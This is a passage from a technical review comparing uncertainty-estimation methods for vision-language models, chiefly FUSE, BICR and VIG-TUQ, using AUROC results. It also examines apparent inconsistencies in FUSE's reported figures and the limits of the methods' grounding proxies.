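$$m = \frac{m_0/\sigma_0^2 + e\,n^2/\tau^2}{1/\sigma_0^2 + n^2/\tau^2}$$

The final score adds a multiple of the combined standard deviation. The test used a single model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, with 50 sampled answers per question. These are the AUROC values:

| Method | VQAv2 | OKVQA | AdVQA |
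|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.840 | 0.712 | 0.757 |
| EigenScore | 0.850 | 0.741 | 0.766 |
| UMPIRE | 0.862 | 0.750 | 0.773 |
| FUSE, answers only | 0.853 | 0.746 | 0.763 |
| FUSE, input only | 0.322 | 0.230 | 0.283 |
| FUSE, both parts | 0.883 | 0.761 | 0.796 |

FUSE beat semantic entropy by 0.039 to 0.049. But EigenScore, a text method that also measures the space spanned by the answers' activations, nearly matched the part of FUSE that uses only the answers. UMPIRE, which was designed for models with images, came even closer to the full method. FUSE's measure of the input appears to add 0.015 to 0.033.

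On OKVQA, the input measure by itself has an AUROC of 0.230, which means that correct answers usually had higher uncertainty than incorrect ones. Reversing the score would give 0.770, which is better than the complete method and requires no sampled answers. But Zhang and Carlone also report a positive correlation between this measure and the error rate, which suggests the opposite. If the AUROC is right, the measure can't be capturing ambiguity as described, because more ambiguous inputs should lead to more mistakes.

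The formulas also make it hard to explain why combining the two parts helps. With 50 samples and activations of 5,120 numbers, the standard deviation τ/n is only about 0.003. The input estimate would need similar precision to move the average noticeably, which seems unlikely over a varied set of questions. The final addition should not affect ranking, because every question has the same number of samples and therefore the same combined standard deviation, and adding a constant doesn't change the order. Yet the paper reports AUROC values 0.003 to 0.004 higher with the addition. Either the implementation differs from the published formulas, or repeated runs vary by at least that much.

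FUSE misses the same kind of error as semantic entropy. Asked when an aircraft in a picture was made, the model confidently gave the wrong year, and FUSE scored the uncertainty at 0.03 out of 1. The score was also low when the model gave the same calorie count for a meal in every sample. FUSE's measure of the input didn't raise the score in either case, although a photograph of a meal hardly determines its calories.

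### How do the gains compare?

For each method, the fairest measure of what the image adds is a comparison with the nearest version that lacks it.

| Method | Compared with | Average gain in AUROC | Models and datasets | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BICR | P(IK) | 0.021 | 5 and 7 | Activations and graded answers |
| VIG-TUQ | Token entropy | 0.029 | 7 and 4 | Token probabilities, attention and some graded answers |
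| FUSE | Its answer-based part | 0.026 | 1 and 3 | Activations, a trained add-on and many sampled answers |

The gains are similar in size, but they don't show which method is best, because none of the three studies compared its method with the other two. Each method was also tested by its own developers. How BICR compares with semantic entropy is also unknown, because VLCB doesn't include semantic entropy.

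VIG-TUQ and FUSE were both compared with semantic entropy on OKVQA and AdVQA. VIG-TUQ scored 0.011 and 0.001 below it, while FUSE scored 0.049 and 0.039 above it. These results favor FUSE, but Zhang and Carlone counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, whereas Hoche and colleagues used a language model to grade answers. The two groups also tested different models, and FUSE had the advantage of 50 samples.

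All three methods need access to a model's internals, and the evidence comes mostly from short answers. BICR also scores the prompt before the model generates an answer, so it can't identify which claim in a long description is wrong.

Each method also relies on a proxy for grounding. Khanmohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that a difference between the activations for the real and black images is necessary for grounding but doesn't prove it. Measuring whether the image affected the answer can detect a guess from the language prior, but not a misreading such as "pouch" for a bag, because a misreading also depends on the image.
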